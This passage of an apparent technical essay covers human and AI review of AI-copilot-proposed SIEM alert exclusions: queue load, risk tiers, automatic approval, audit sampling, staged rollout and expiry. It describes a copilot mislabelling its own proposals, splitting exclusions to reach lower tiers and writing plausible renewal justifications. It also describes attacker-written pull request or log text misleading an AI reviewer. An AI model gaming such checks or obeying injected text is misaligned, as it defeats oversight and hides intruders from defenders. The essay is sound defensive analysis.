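1 / (changes the reviewer can clear per day − changes that arrive per day)

If a team can review 12 changes a day, the average wait is a sixth of a day when six changes arrive daily, one day when 11 arrive, and two days when 11.5 arrive. The team should therefore plan for about ten changes a day.

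### The cost of waiting

Slow reviews also cause problems. While Proposal B (the exclusion for the deployment agent's full path on the application servers) sits in the queue, the PowerShell rule keeps producing about 13 deployment alerts a day. At the 12.5 minutes per investigation that Panther cites, analysts would spend more than two and a half hours a day on alerts that a ten-minute review could prevent. Closing the alerts at a glance takes less time, but analysts could dismiss an intruder's command along with them. Long waits also tempt engineers to add the exclusion in the SIEM's console, where nobody reviews it.

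Some proposals aren't worth reviewing. If an exclusion would remove two alerts a month, and an analyst closes each in 30 seconds, it would take ten months to save the time spent on a ten-minute review. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a draft policy for an open-source collection of compiler tools, proposes a "golden rule" that reviewing a contribution shouldn't cost a project more than it gains from the change.

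### How many changes to expect

Nobody seems to have published how many suppressions AI systems propose or how long people spend reviewing them, but triage figures allow a rough upper limit. Luft (2026) reports in *Agentic alert triage works. Anthropic and Databricks published the staffing bill* that Databricks' agents handled more than 18,000 low-severity alerts, apparently in their first 30 days, and escalated 3.2% of them. About 17,400 were not escalated. If a tuning system drafted one exclusion for every 20 of these, the minimum group size in DevToCash's code, it would draft about 870 in a month, or 40 per working day. The true number would be lower, since one noisy program can account for hundreds of alerts.

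Detection teams have little spare capacity for this. *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* (Williams, 2026) reports the SANS survey that supplied the earlier figures on version control and peer review. According to SANS and Anvilogic, 80% of respondents were barely keeping pace with threats or falling behind. Axoflow's *Closing the Data-Detection Gap* splits this into 56% barely keeping pace and 24% falling behind, with only 18% staying ahead. These answers are about threats and don't measure review queues, but 72% named time and resources as an obstacle to detection-as-code. While 59% of teams track their false positive rate, only 14% make reducing it a priority.

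Axoflow also notes that nearly a third of respondents skipped the questions on detection-as-code, and that only 38% of those who answered test their rules automatically. If the survey's 58% for peer review also covers only those who answered, about 40% of all respondents reported having it, and many teams would be starting without peer review.

### What happened to code review

The other evidence on volume comes from software development, and is used here because no such evidence exists for detection rules. Exclusions differ from code changes in important ways. They are usually much shorter, so they take less time to read, and a bad exclusion reduces alerts, whereas bad code tends to break something.

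Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has the largest set of measured review times. Its 2025 study, as summarised in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review times were 91% longer. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, with data from 22,000 developers, reports a fivefold increase in median review time and that teams merged 31% more pull requests with no review. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* adds that an AI agent reviewed a quarter of pull requests. These are a vendor's correlations, and AI may not have caused all of the delay.

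Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that each developer submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier and that the average change doubled in size. They attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

Studies of public projects on GitHub disagree about whether agents' pull requests take more time and effort to review than people's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' requests took slightly longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites work by Zhong and others in which AI-written code needed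 11.8% more rounds of review.

The choice of projects explains some of the disagreement. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of AI-written pull requests. But in the projects where they could compare AI and human work, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The definition of a reviewer also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' requests got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who had prompted the agent counted as a reviewer.

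The same study also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones.

That doesn't mean the reviews were careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and they left 22% fewer comments on the code. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

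Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains the rise in approvals better than improvement in the agents does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They had no direct measure of quality, though, so the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. If habit is the cause, a company that tries to review 40 proposals a day at three minutes each will get something close to automatic approval, even though a person signs off on each one. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck a sample whenever one person approves a long run of changes.

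### How open-source projects responded

Open-source maintainers met this problem early because anyone can send them a change. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts many cloud software projects, the discussion at one of them, Kyverno, started with the message "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes". Reviewing those PRs at ten minutes each would take more than three hours.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies from popular projects and found that 83.3% allow AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Most of those that allow it set conditions, and 67.3% of all the policies require close human involvement. When contributors send poor AI-written work anyway, the most common remedy is to close the pull request with little or no review. Godot, a game engine with too few qualified reviewers, is among the projects that have responded with bans.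 It announced that it would bar autonomous agents and substantial pieces of AI-written code, and require a person to approve every change.

In the discussion of LLVM's draft policy, one participant imagined a poor AI-written change with three reviewers. Two are maintainers who give up on it for lack of time, and the third, the submitter's coworker, approves it. The change then meets the project's approval requirement even though the people best placed to object have stopped reviewing it. Any team with an overloaded queue faces the same risk. The draft wouldn't let AI make the final decision on a contribution.

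A company has an advantage over these projects because it controls the copilot that sends the proposals and can make it send fewer.

### Combining duplicates and capping the queue

Forty proposals rarely come from 40 separate problems. The deployment agent may set off a dozen rules, and a copilot that works through alerts rule by rule will draft a dozen exclusions for it. A reviewer who sees those exclusions together can call the server team once about all of them. If the 40 proposals fall into ten groups of four, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on the first in each group and two on each of the others, the day's review takes 160 minutes instead of 400.

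The copilot may combine the exclusions as well as the evidence, which is dangerous because twelve narrow exclusions can become one allowlist entry that trusts the agent everywhere, including in rules it never triggered. It is safer to group the proposals on the reviewer's screen but keep each edit separate, with its own list of the attacks it would hide. A large group may also mean that the vendor's rule is at fault. In the SANS survey, 66% of false positives came from vendor-supplied rules, so one complaint to the vendor might replace several exclusions.

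A cap limits how many proposals can be open at once. GitHub introduced one in June 2026 for public projects swamped by contributions. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a user who reaches the limit has to close or merge one pull request before opening another. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, also from GitHub, adds that pull requests opened by an AI agent count toward the user's limit. A maintainer of Homebrew, a package manager, welcomed the cap because enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews.

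This setting probably won't limit a company's own copilot. It applies only to accounts without write access, and a copilot that creates branches in the company's repository has write access. The company would have to set and enforce its own limit, for instance by having the pipeline close any proposal from the copilot beyond the twelfth.

A cap protects the reviewer's ten minutes, but the noise behind the proposals it holds back continues. Some of that noise will stop without an exclusion, when a software upgrade finishes or someone fixes a faulty script, and those proposals will no longer need review. The copilot also has to choose which drafts to send first. Ranking them by the number of alerts they remove favours broad ones like Proposal A, so the pipeline should test all the drafts and rank only those that pass. A separate limit for each rule would stop one noisy rule, or an intruder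 who deliberately sets it off, from filling all 12 places.

### Risk tiers for suppressions

Combining and capping treat every proposal as equally risky, whereas risk tiers let a team focus its reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. At Meta, a model scores each code change by how likely it is to cause an incident, and only low-scoring changes can skip human review. A detection team can't easily copy this because it would need many examples of exclusions that had hidden a real attack, and it knows of very few. It can instead write the tiers by hand, based on the breadth and privilege of the exclusion and the results of the must-alert tests.

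| Tier | Which changes | Who approves | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send back | An ordinary program can satisfy the exclusion, and a stricter version removes the same alerts; or a knowledge entry makes the copilot dismiss a test attack | Nobody, until the proposer revises it | Proposal A; Proposal C |
| Two people | The exclusion hides a test attack that no other rule catches; or the change affects a shared allowlist, a knowledge entry or a must-alert test | A detection engineer and someone who knows the activity | Proposal B; a version of C that passes its tests |
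| One person | The exclusion hides no test attack, or other live rules catch every attack it hides | One reviewer who didn't request it | An exclusion for a backup program that runs only fixed jobs |
| Automatic | The change only makes an existing exclusion narrower, or corrects a comment | The pipeline | Replacing `\deployagent.exe` with the agent's full path |

B looks like a careful exclusion, but it needs two people because no other rule catches the attack it hides and only the server team knows how well the company guards the agent. The pipeline would send back both versions of C, because even the narrower one still hid one test attack.

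The tiers help only if they keep most proposals away from people. Suppose the pipeline sends back 16 of the 40 proposals, approves 14, passes eight to one reviewer and passes two to a pair. At 10 minutes per reviewer for each proposal, the human work is 8 × 10 + 2 × 2 × 10 = 120 minutes, exactly the time available. In this mix, nobody reads 30 of the day's proposals, and many of the 16 sent back will return in a better form the next morning.

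A script should assign the tier from the changed file and the test results, because a copilot may label its own proposals too generously. The script must also consider each rule's exclusions together. Otherwise, a copilot or an impatient engineer could replace one broad exclusion with ten narrow ones that each qualify for a lower tier. The tier should depend on what the change does, because an exclusion as loose as A is just as dangerous when a person writes it. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* also concludes that authorship alone shouldn't decide whether a change counts as risky.

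### Anthropic's review system

Anthropic's description of its own system is the most detailed from a company where AI writes most of the code. In August 2026 Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, reported that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, human review limited how fast the company could move.

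Anthropic sorts its code by risk and now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases still require a person's approval. When someone opens a pull request, several AI reviewers examine it automatically, alongside conventional security scanners. Each AI reviewer has one narrow task, can look up past incidents, and must write a proof that each problem it reports is real. As confidence in these findings grew, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

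A new AI reviewer begins in what Anthropic calls shadow mode. It drafts comments, and a person decides whether to accept them, until the team trusts it. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past it. After that, Anthropic logs every automated approval and its reasons, and people recheck a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

This account comes from a company describing its own controls, which use a product it sells. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but means that about two thirds would have got past them. The account leaves out the size of the audit sample and the number of bad approvals the auditors found, which are the figures another company would most need before copying the design.

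A detection team could use several parts of it. One AI reviewer could look only for exclusions that an ordinary program can satisfy, and another only for claims in the description that the attached alerts don't support. Shadow mode also takes little extra work, since human reviewers already make the decisions that the team would compare with the AI's.

### How accurate an AI reviewer is

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes an AI reviewer at Datadog, a monitoring company, that checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious code. The paper reports accuracy above 99.3%, balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false positive rate of 0.03%.

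Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it can look excellent when attacks are rare. If 50 changes in 1,000 are malicious, a reviewer that approves everything is 95% accurate and catches nothing. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

(share of malicious changes flagged + share of harmless changes passed) / 2

The reviewer that approves everything scores (0 + 1) / 2, or 50%. For Datadog's system, a false positive rate of 0.03% means that it passes 99.97% of harmless changes. A balanced accuracy of 93.5% then gives:

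2 × 0.935 − 0.9997 ≈ 0.87

So the system misses roughly 13% of malicious changes, which is hard to tell from "99.3% accurate". This estimate is rough because the published figures are lower bounds and the test set held only hundreds of pull requests, perhaps a few dozen of them malicious. A set that small also can't reliably measure a false positive rate of 0.03%, so that figure probably comes from live use. The system did catch every malicious commit in a collection of known attacks on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

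These numbers are good for Datadog's purpose. The system alerts the security team and doesn't replace other reviews, so it needs a low false alarm rate. At 0.03%, 10,000 changes a week produce about three false alarms, while an early prototype with a rate above 10% would have produced more than a thousand. Misses matter more for an AI reviewer that approves exclusions, because a false alarm only sends a harmless proposal to a person, while a miss lets through an exclusion that hides attacks. If two of the 40 daily proposals were bad and the reviewer approved 13% of those, about 65 bad exclusions would go live in a year of 250 working days. A team should therefore set the reviewer to refer more proposals to people, even if most turn out to be fine.

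People also make mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI missed 17% of attacks. But bad exclusions may be harder for an AI reviewer to catch than the changes in Datadog's tests, especially if the reviewer shares the copilot's blind spots. The malicious code that Lamb and colleagues describe steals passwords or hides its instructions in encoded text, while a bad exclusion can be one more program name that a well-meaning person adds to a list of 30.

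The text accompanying a change can also mislead an AI reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a carefully worded pull request can get known vulnerabilities past AI review, and that attackers can keep refining the wording when they can see how a project has set up its reviewer. Exclusions carry a further risk because the attached alerts contain command lines and file names that an intruder may have written. The AI reviewer can judge the changed rule and the test results before it sees the description. The pipeline should also mark the log text as untrusted data, although no marking guarantees that a model will ignore instructions inside it. Lamb and colleagues had Datadog's attack specialists try to deceive their system in this way, and used the results to improve it.

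### Automatic approval

Meta has gone furthest with approval by software alone. Adams and colleagues describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. A change has to pass fixed rules, a limit on its risk score and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer can approve it only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and if its confidence is at least eight out of ten. (RuleForge's trouble with self-rated confidence is a reason for caution here.)

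The requirements depend on where a change comes from. When a fixed program makes the same edit in thousands of places, Meta reviews the program once and accepts all its edits. When an AI agent writes the changes from a standing set of instructions, each change goes through the checks, and the instructions must have had no incidents and few reversals over the previous 60 days. Each set of instructions also has a daily cap. After approval, a delay leaves time for a person to object.

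Meta reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would exist without it, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally true. The 35% cut they report in median review time is more believable.

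Smaller companies have done the same. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%.

This evidence applies poorly to suppressions because all of it relies on failures that somebody notices. When faulty code takes down a website, engineers reverse the change and record an incident, but an exclusion that hides an intruder prompts neither response. A copilot could propose a bad exclusion every day for 60 days and finish with a perfect record. Automatic approval would have to be based on a record from another source, such as attacks planted by a red team or exclusions that an auditor has checked.

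Some detection products already treat a lack of false positives as a sign that a change is safe. Luft, a founder of LimaCharlie, describes a service from the company in which an AI agent writes rules to remove false positives when someone complains about them. Luft suggests that a security provider try a detection change on its own systems and, after a day without false positives, push it to every customer. That is a sensible check for a new rule that might be noisy, but an exclusion that hides everything would also pass it. LimaCharlie lets customers require a person's approval for sensitive actions, and a provider could include exclusions among them.

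Meta's practice of reviewing the program that makes the edits, instead of each edit, is useful when the edits can only narrow an exclusion. An example is a short script that replaces bare file names with full paths. Once someone has checked the script, the pipeline can merge its edits without further review, and the worst result is extra false alarms. The practice fails for a template that adds exclusions, because the template can guarantee that each exclusion names a full path and a group of servers, but the excluded software may still be an intruder's.

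### How many approvals to audit

If the pipeline approves changes by itself, the company has to audit some of them afterwards. The sample size calculation is the same as for the must-alert tests. If a share *p* of the automatic approvals are bad, a random sample of about 3/*p* approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The table assumes ten minutes per audit.

| Share of automatic approvals that are bad | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Auditor's time |
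|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

The company's reviewer has 120 minutes a day, or 500 hours in a working year. An audit large enough to be expected to find a problem that occurs once in 1,000 approvals would take all of that time, leaving none for the proposals that need a person. The company makes 14 automatic approvals a day, or 3,500 a year, so a sample of about 2,000 would be enough, but auditing it would still take most of the reviewer's time.

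Auditors also have to recognise bad approvals when they see them. If they miss 46% of them, as the analysts misled by AI verdicts did in Bono's trial, the audit needs about 550 samples instead of 299. Auditors, like reviewers, should therefore start with the log records.

A risk-weighted sample like Anthropic's requires fewer audits. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is bad, and half of the bad ones fall in the riskiest tenth. Then one in 200 approvals in that tenth is bad, and a random sample of about 600 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one bad approval. This reduction depends on knowing which tenth is riskiest, so a few audits should still be random, to catch bad approvals among changes assumed to be safe.

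Planting errors tests the review pipeline faster than waiting for real ones. A red team can submit 30 bad exclusions to a copy of the pipeline in an afternoon. If the pipeline approves even one, the company has found a fault that a random audit might have taken a year to reach. If it rejects all 30, the miss rate for exclusions like those is probably below 10%. Planted errors measure how well the pipeline detects bad exclusions, while an audit measures how many it has let through.

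When an audit finds a bad approval, reversing that change isn't enough. Meta can pause automatic approval for a source that causes an incident, and permanently block particular sets of instructions. A detection team could do the same for copilot proposals of the same type as the bad one, then recheck earlier proposals that passed for the same reason.

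## Release, expiry and re-examination after a change is merged

A pipeline normally deploys a merged exclusion everywhere at once, and most exclusions in the public Sigma rules are still in force three years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran advise companies that use those rules to treat the merge as the last review an exclusion will get. A company can review its own exclusions again after the merge by releasing them in stages and making them expire.

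Suppose the invented company has merged Proposal B, which stops the PowerShell rule from alerting on the real deployment agent on the application servers. The server team traced the three unscheduled commands to a repair job. Two people then accepted that B hides one test attack, in which an intruder sends commands through the real agent.

### Tag first, then exclude on a few servers

In the first week, the rule still alerts as before, and the SIEM tags each alert that B would have removed, about 91 at 13 a day. Analysts handle these alerts as usual but don't see the tag, because knowing that two colleagues have already accepted the activity could influence their verdicts.

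The backtest has already counted the alerts that B would have removed in the past. Tagging adds new alerts with new verdicts, and it can expose a filter that doesn't do what its author meant. Microsoft gives an example of such a filter by accident, in its guidance on false positives in Sentinel:

```kusto
| where IPAddress != '10.0.0.8' and UserPrincipalName != 'user@microsoft.com'
```

According to the guidance, this exception applies only if the user and the address appear in the same alert. But the line keeps only records in which both the user and the address differ from those in the exception, so it hides everything this user does from any address and everything anyone does from this address. If someone stole the user's password and signed in from another country, the rule wouldn't alert. The tags would probably reveal the mistake the first time the user worked from home.

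In the second week, B takes effect on four of the company's 40 application servers. CrowdStrike and other makers of software for individual computers can send a release to some machines before others. A SIEM runs its rules centrally, so the team has to limit B through its filter, which lists four server names instead of the prefix `APP-SRV-`. The SIEM keeps alerting on the other 36 servers. If nothing goes wrong, the team restores the prefix in the third week.

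The team should stop the rollout if:

- an analyst judges a tagged alert to be a real attack, or nobody can explain it
- a tagged alert matches no scheduled installation
- the tags appear on machines or accounts that the proposal didn't mention, or far more often than the backtest predicted
- alerts from the four servers fall by more than the tags predicted
- a test attack on one of the four servers raises no alert, apart from the one that the approvers accepted

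### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes a sensor that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows machines, and it reverted the update at 05:27. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update was detection content, not new program code. The content was a set of criteria for spotting attackers who misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate.

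CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. The definition of this type of content listed 21, but the sensor supplied only 20. The validator checked the new criteria against the definition, so they passed. The 12 automated test cases didn't expose the mismatch because they all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the criteria released on 19 July required a particular value in that field, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

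The test of B on `TEST-WIN-01`, which never reached the exclusion, had the same fault.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to content updates. For the July update, CrowdStrike relied on a stress test from March, the validator, and four earlier releases of the same type, which had worked but had not used the 21st field.

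A staged release would have limited the damage, though it wouldn't have corrected the miscount. The crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor a notification of the relevant kind, so the first group of machines would probably have failed quickly. If that group had held 1% of the machines, the other 99% would have kept running. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step. It lists crashes, sudden increases in false positives and performance problems as failures this process should contain.

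A harmful exclusion causes none of CrowdStrike's three signs. It doesn't crash anything, needs hardly any computing power and reduces the number of alerts, so a team watching for those signs would release it everywhere.

Waiting longer at each stage doesn't solve this, because successful attacks are as rare among tagged alerts as in a backtest. At the rate used earlier, the team would need more than six years of tagging for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The first week is therefore a check on the filter's scope. To find out which attacks B hides, the team has to carry out attacks itself on the servers where B is active.

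In early 2026, Microsoft let administrators see six built-in tuning rules that suppress alerts in Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting individual computers, for ten days before the rules became active by default (Microsoft, 2026). Customers could use that time to opt out, but reading a rule is less informative than seeing which of your own alerts it would remove. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* describes a more useful safeguard for some Office 365 alerts, in which software investigates the tuned alert at once and can reopen it. This can expose a mistaken suppression, provided the automated investigation recognises the attack.

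### Which products let an exception expire

Proposal B came with a comment that said "remove after 90 days", but the SIEM ignores comments. If the exclusion is part of the rule's text, the company needs a daily job that reads each exclusion's expiry date from the repository, removes the filter when the date arrives and deploys the result. (A term of 91 days is slightly better than 90. An exclusion merged on a Monday for 90 days ends on a Sunday, when few people are around to handle the alerts that return.)

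Products often have built-in expiry for exceptions that users create in the console. Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions*, Datadog's *Suppressions*, Google's *Configure alert suppression* and Microsoft's *Suppress alerts from Defender for Cloud* describe the expiry options. Splunk's suppressions also have a time limit.

| Type of exception | Does it expire? | Record of the hidden activity |
|---|---|---|
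| Elastic, rule exception | On an optional date | No alert, only raw logs |
| Datadog, suppression | On an optional date | No alert, only raw logs |
| Splunk, suppression | At the end of a set period | The alert, hidden from the main queue |
| Microsoft Sentinel, automation rule | After 24 hours by default | A closed incident with the reason |
| Microsoft Sentinel, edit to the rule's query | No | No alert, only raw logs |
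| Microsoft Defender for Cloud, suppression rule | After six months at most | A dismissed alert |
| Google SecOps, exclusion | No, somebody has to disable it | No alert, only raw logs |

Support for expiry also varies within products. Elastic doesn't offer an expiry date for endpoint exceptions, which also apply to the protection software on the computers. Google has suppressions that expire on their own, but they are part of its automated response playbooks. Splunk's risk scores have a separate kind of exclusion, which can run until a set date or indefinitely.

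Sentinel's 24-hour default suits the overnight emergency exclusion described earlier, although Microsoft supports creating such an exclusion from an incident only in the Azure portal. Planned exclusions go through tests and peer review when they're written as rule text, but then they last until somebody edits the rule. A team that moves its exclusions from the console to the repository may lose their expiry dates unless it builds the daily job.

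Plain-language instructions also need an end date. Straka describes how Red Canary reviews and audits them but doesn't mention expiry. A customer could write the date into the instruction, but then an AI agent has to check whether it has passed. Ordinary software should check the end dates of both instructions and knowledge entries.

### Storing and sampling what an exclusion hides

To decide whether to renew an exclusion, a team needs to know which alerts the exclusion has been hiding. In *Splunk Enterprise Security*, a thread on Splunk's user forum, GenericSplunkUs reported that new alerts had started to arrive after some suppressions expired. The user believed that the old suppressions used to hide these alerts and wanted to check that they were false before suppressing them again, but couldn't find a history of what had been suppressed.

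Splunk keeps suppressed alerts but leaves them out of its dashboards unless an administrator changes the default setting. Its throttling feature, however, prevents alerts from being created. Some of the new Defender tuning rules turn an alert into what Microsoft calls a behaviour record, which creates no incident but remains available to investigators.

Where a product keeps nothing, the team can deploy a second copy of the rule with the filter reversed:

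```yaml
condition: selection and filter
```

This copy of the rule matches exactly what the exclusion hides, and it should write its matches to a store instead of the analysts' queue. Elastic's low-priority duplicate rule works in a similar way. Relying on raw logs is risky, because a company that keeps them for 30 days will have lost the first two months of evidence by day 90.

Nobody can read every event in the store. With 900 exclusions in force, reading one hidden event from each would take 15 hours a week, at a minute per event. In the example from the previous section, two of the ten exclusions that people approved each day needed two approvers. If the team samples only that riskiest fifth, the work falls to three hours a week. A script can check the rest against outside sources, such as the installation schedule, and send the team only the events that don't match.

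Another option is to leave one of the 40 application servers out of B permanently. Analysts would get an alert from the deployment agent about every three days and investigate it like any other. This would keep producing new verdicts with little extra work, but it would not show whether there is an intruder on the other 39 servers.

### Rerunning the must-alert tests

An exclusion can become dangerous without anybody editing it. For example, the company accepts an exclusion for its backup program because a second rule catches the attack that the exclusion hides. Six weeks later, a software update stops the logs that the second rule reads. Nothing catches the attack now, and the pipeline doesn't run because nobody has changed a rule.

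Scheduled must-alert tests find this, as long as they run end to end on real machines. With a weekly run, the gap would last three and a half days on average before a test failed, and with a nightly run about half a day. The list of attacks should include those the team knowingly let an exclusion hide, along with the rule that is supposed to catch each one. The same schedule can cover knowledge entries, which are also retested after a model upgrade.

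### How much work renewal takes

If the team merges ten exclusions every day and each lasts 90 days, the number in force levels off at 10 × 90 = 900, and ten come up for renewal each day. Without expiry, 3,650 would be in force after a year, and the total would keep growing.

The figure of 900 assumes that the team lets every exclusion lapse. A renewed exclusion comes back 90 days later, along with the new ones. If the team renews a share *q* of the exclusions that come up, the number returning each day eventually reaches:

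10 / (1 − *q*)

The table uses an average of 12 minutes of reviewers' time per exclusion because the ten exclusions that people approved in the previous section's example took 120 minutes.

| Share renewed | Returning each day | In force | Reviewers' time each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 900 | 2 hours |
| 50% | 20 | 1,800 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 50 | 4,500 | 10 hours |
| 90% | 100 | 9,000 | 20 hours |

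These totals build up gradually. At 80%, about 24 exclusions a day are coming back by the end of the first year. New proposals already fill the two hours a day that the company's reviewer has, so even the first row requires more staff or less work per renewal.

The easiest way to save effort is to let unused exclusions lapse without asking anybody. Cisco's *Analyze expired rules in access control policy* shows a helpful format from firewalls, a list of expired rules with each rule's expiry date, number of matches and last match. If an exclusion has matched nothing for 30 days, removing it will probably bring back no alerts. The team will occasionally remove an exclusion for a job that runs once a year, and somebody will have to propose it again.

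A longer term reduces the number of exclusions returning for review each day only if more of them stop being needed before their review. If the team doubled the term to 180 days and still renewed the same share, just as many would return each day, and twice as many would be in force. If 80% are still needed after each 90 days, about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) are still needed after 180, and the number returning each day levels off at about 28 instead of 50. The drawback is that unneeded exclusions stay in force longer. That seems acceptable for an exclusion that names one file in a protected folder and hides no test attack. B hides one, so it should keep the shorter term.

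### When renewal becomes a formality

A reviewer with 50 renewals a day may be tempted to approve them all with one button. *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a tool for Defender for Cloud that offers this. Every day, the tool checks for suppression rules about to expire and emails somebody a choice between "Extend All", which adds a preset number of days to each of them, and "Do Nothing".

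The tool's button extends every enabled suppression that is about to expire. In the example behind the tool, a company's penetration testers (people it has hired to attack its systems) need three more weeks, so the company sensibly wants to extend the suppressions that cover their work. But the button also extends suppressions that have nothing to do with the testers. The email doesn't let the recipient choose which ones to extend, and the process doesn't require evidence about what the suppressions have hidden.

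Dhananjeyan and Kumaran want exclusions to have expiry dates so that "standing indefinitely becomes a decision rather than a default". A person who clicks "Extend All" each time technically makes that decision, but the exclusions last as long as they would have without expiry dates.

A copilot could make the formality harder to notice by writing a separate, plausible justification for every renewal. The most likely justification is that the exclusion has been in force for 90 days without an incident. That is poor evidence, because the exclusion hid the alerts that might have revealed one. CrowdStrike's confidence in its four earlier releases had a similar weakness.

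Software can safely remove exclusions automatically, since the worst result is noise. Automatic renewal is defensible only when the evidence comes from outside the exclusion, such as when every hidden event matches the installation schedule and the must-alert test results have not changed. Even then, a person should review every second renewal. The team should also track how many renewals it refuses. If it has approved 200 in a row, it could include a few exclusions for software the company no longer uses, without telling the reviewers, and check whether they object.

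### Proposal B on day 90

The daily job opens a renewal request for B on day 76, which leaves two weeks to decide.

In the first history, the company still uses the deployment agent. The store holds about 820 hidden events. This is fewer than a rate of 13 a day would produce, because B hid little or nothing for the first two weeks. All but two of the events match the installation schedule. The server team says those two came from rerunning a failed installation by hand, and the server's own records confirm both commands. The tests give the same results as on the day of the merge, so B still hides an intruder who works through the real agent, and no other rule catches such an intruder.

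The approvers have good reason to renew B, but they can change it when they do. They now have 90 days of real commands, which may be enough to write the script suggested earlier, which would close an alert only if the program, server, schedule and installation script all match. They renew B for 30 days while somebody builds the script. If nobody answers the request by day 90, B lapses and the 13 alerts a day return, which is annoying but makes somebody likely to deal with the request.

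In the second history, the company retired the agent on day 45 and nobody told the security team. Without an expiry date, B would stay in the rule for years. An intruder with administrator rights on an application server could put their own program at the agent's old path and run encoded commands without raising this alert. With the expiry date, the renewal request shows that the last match was on day 45, the server team confirms the retirement, and the job removes B without any alerts returning. The company was still exposed for 45 days for no benefit, so it would be better if retiring software also triggered a search for its exclusions and knowledge entries.

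Suppose the store also contains three matches from day 71, 26 days after the agent was removed. Either the server team missed a machine or somebody is using the old path, and the company has to find out which. A renewal process that only checks whether an exclusion is still in use would count these matches as a reason to keep B.
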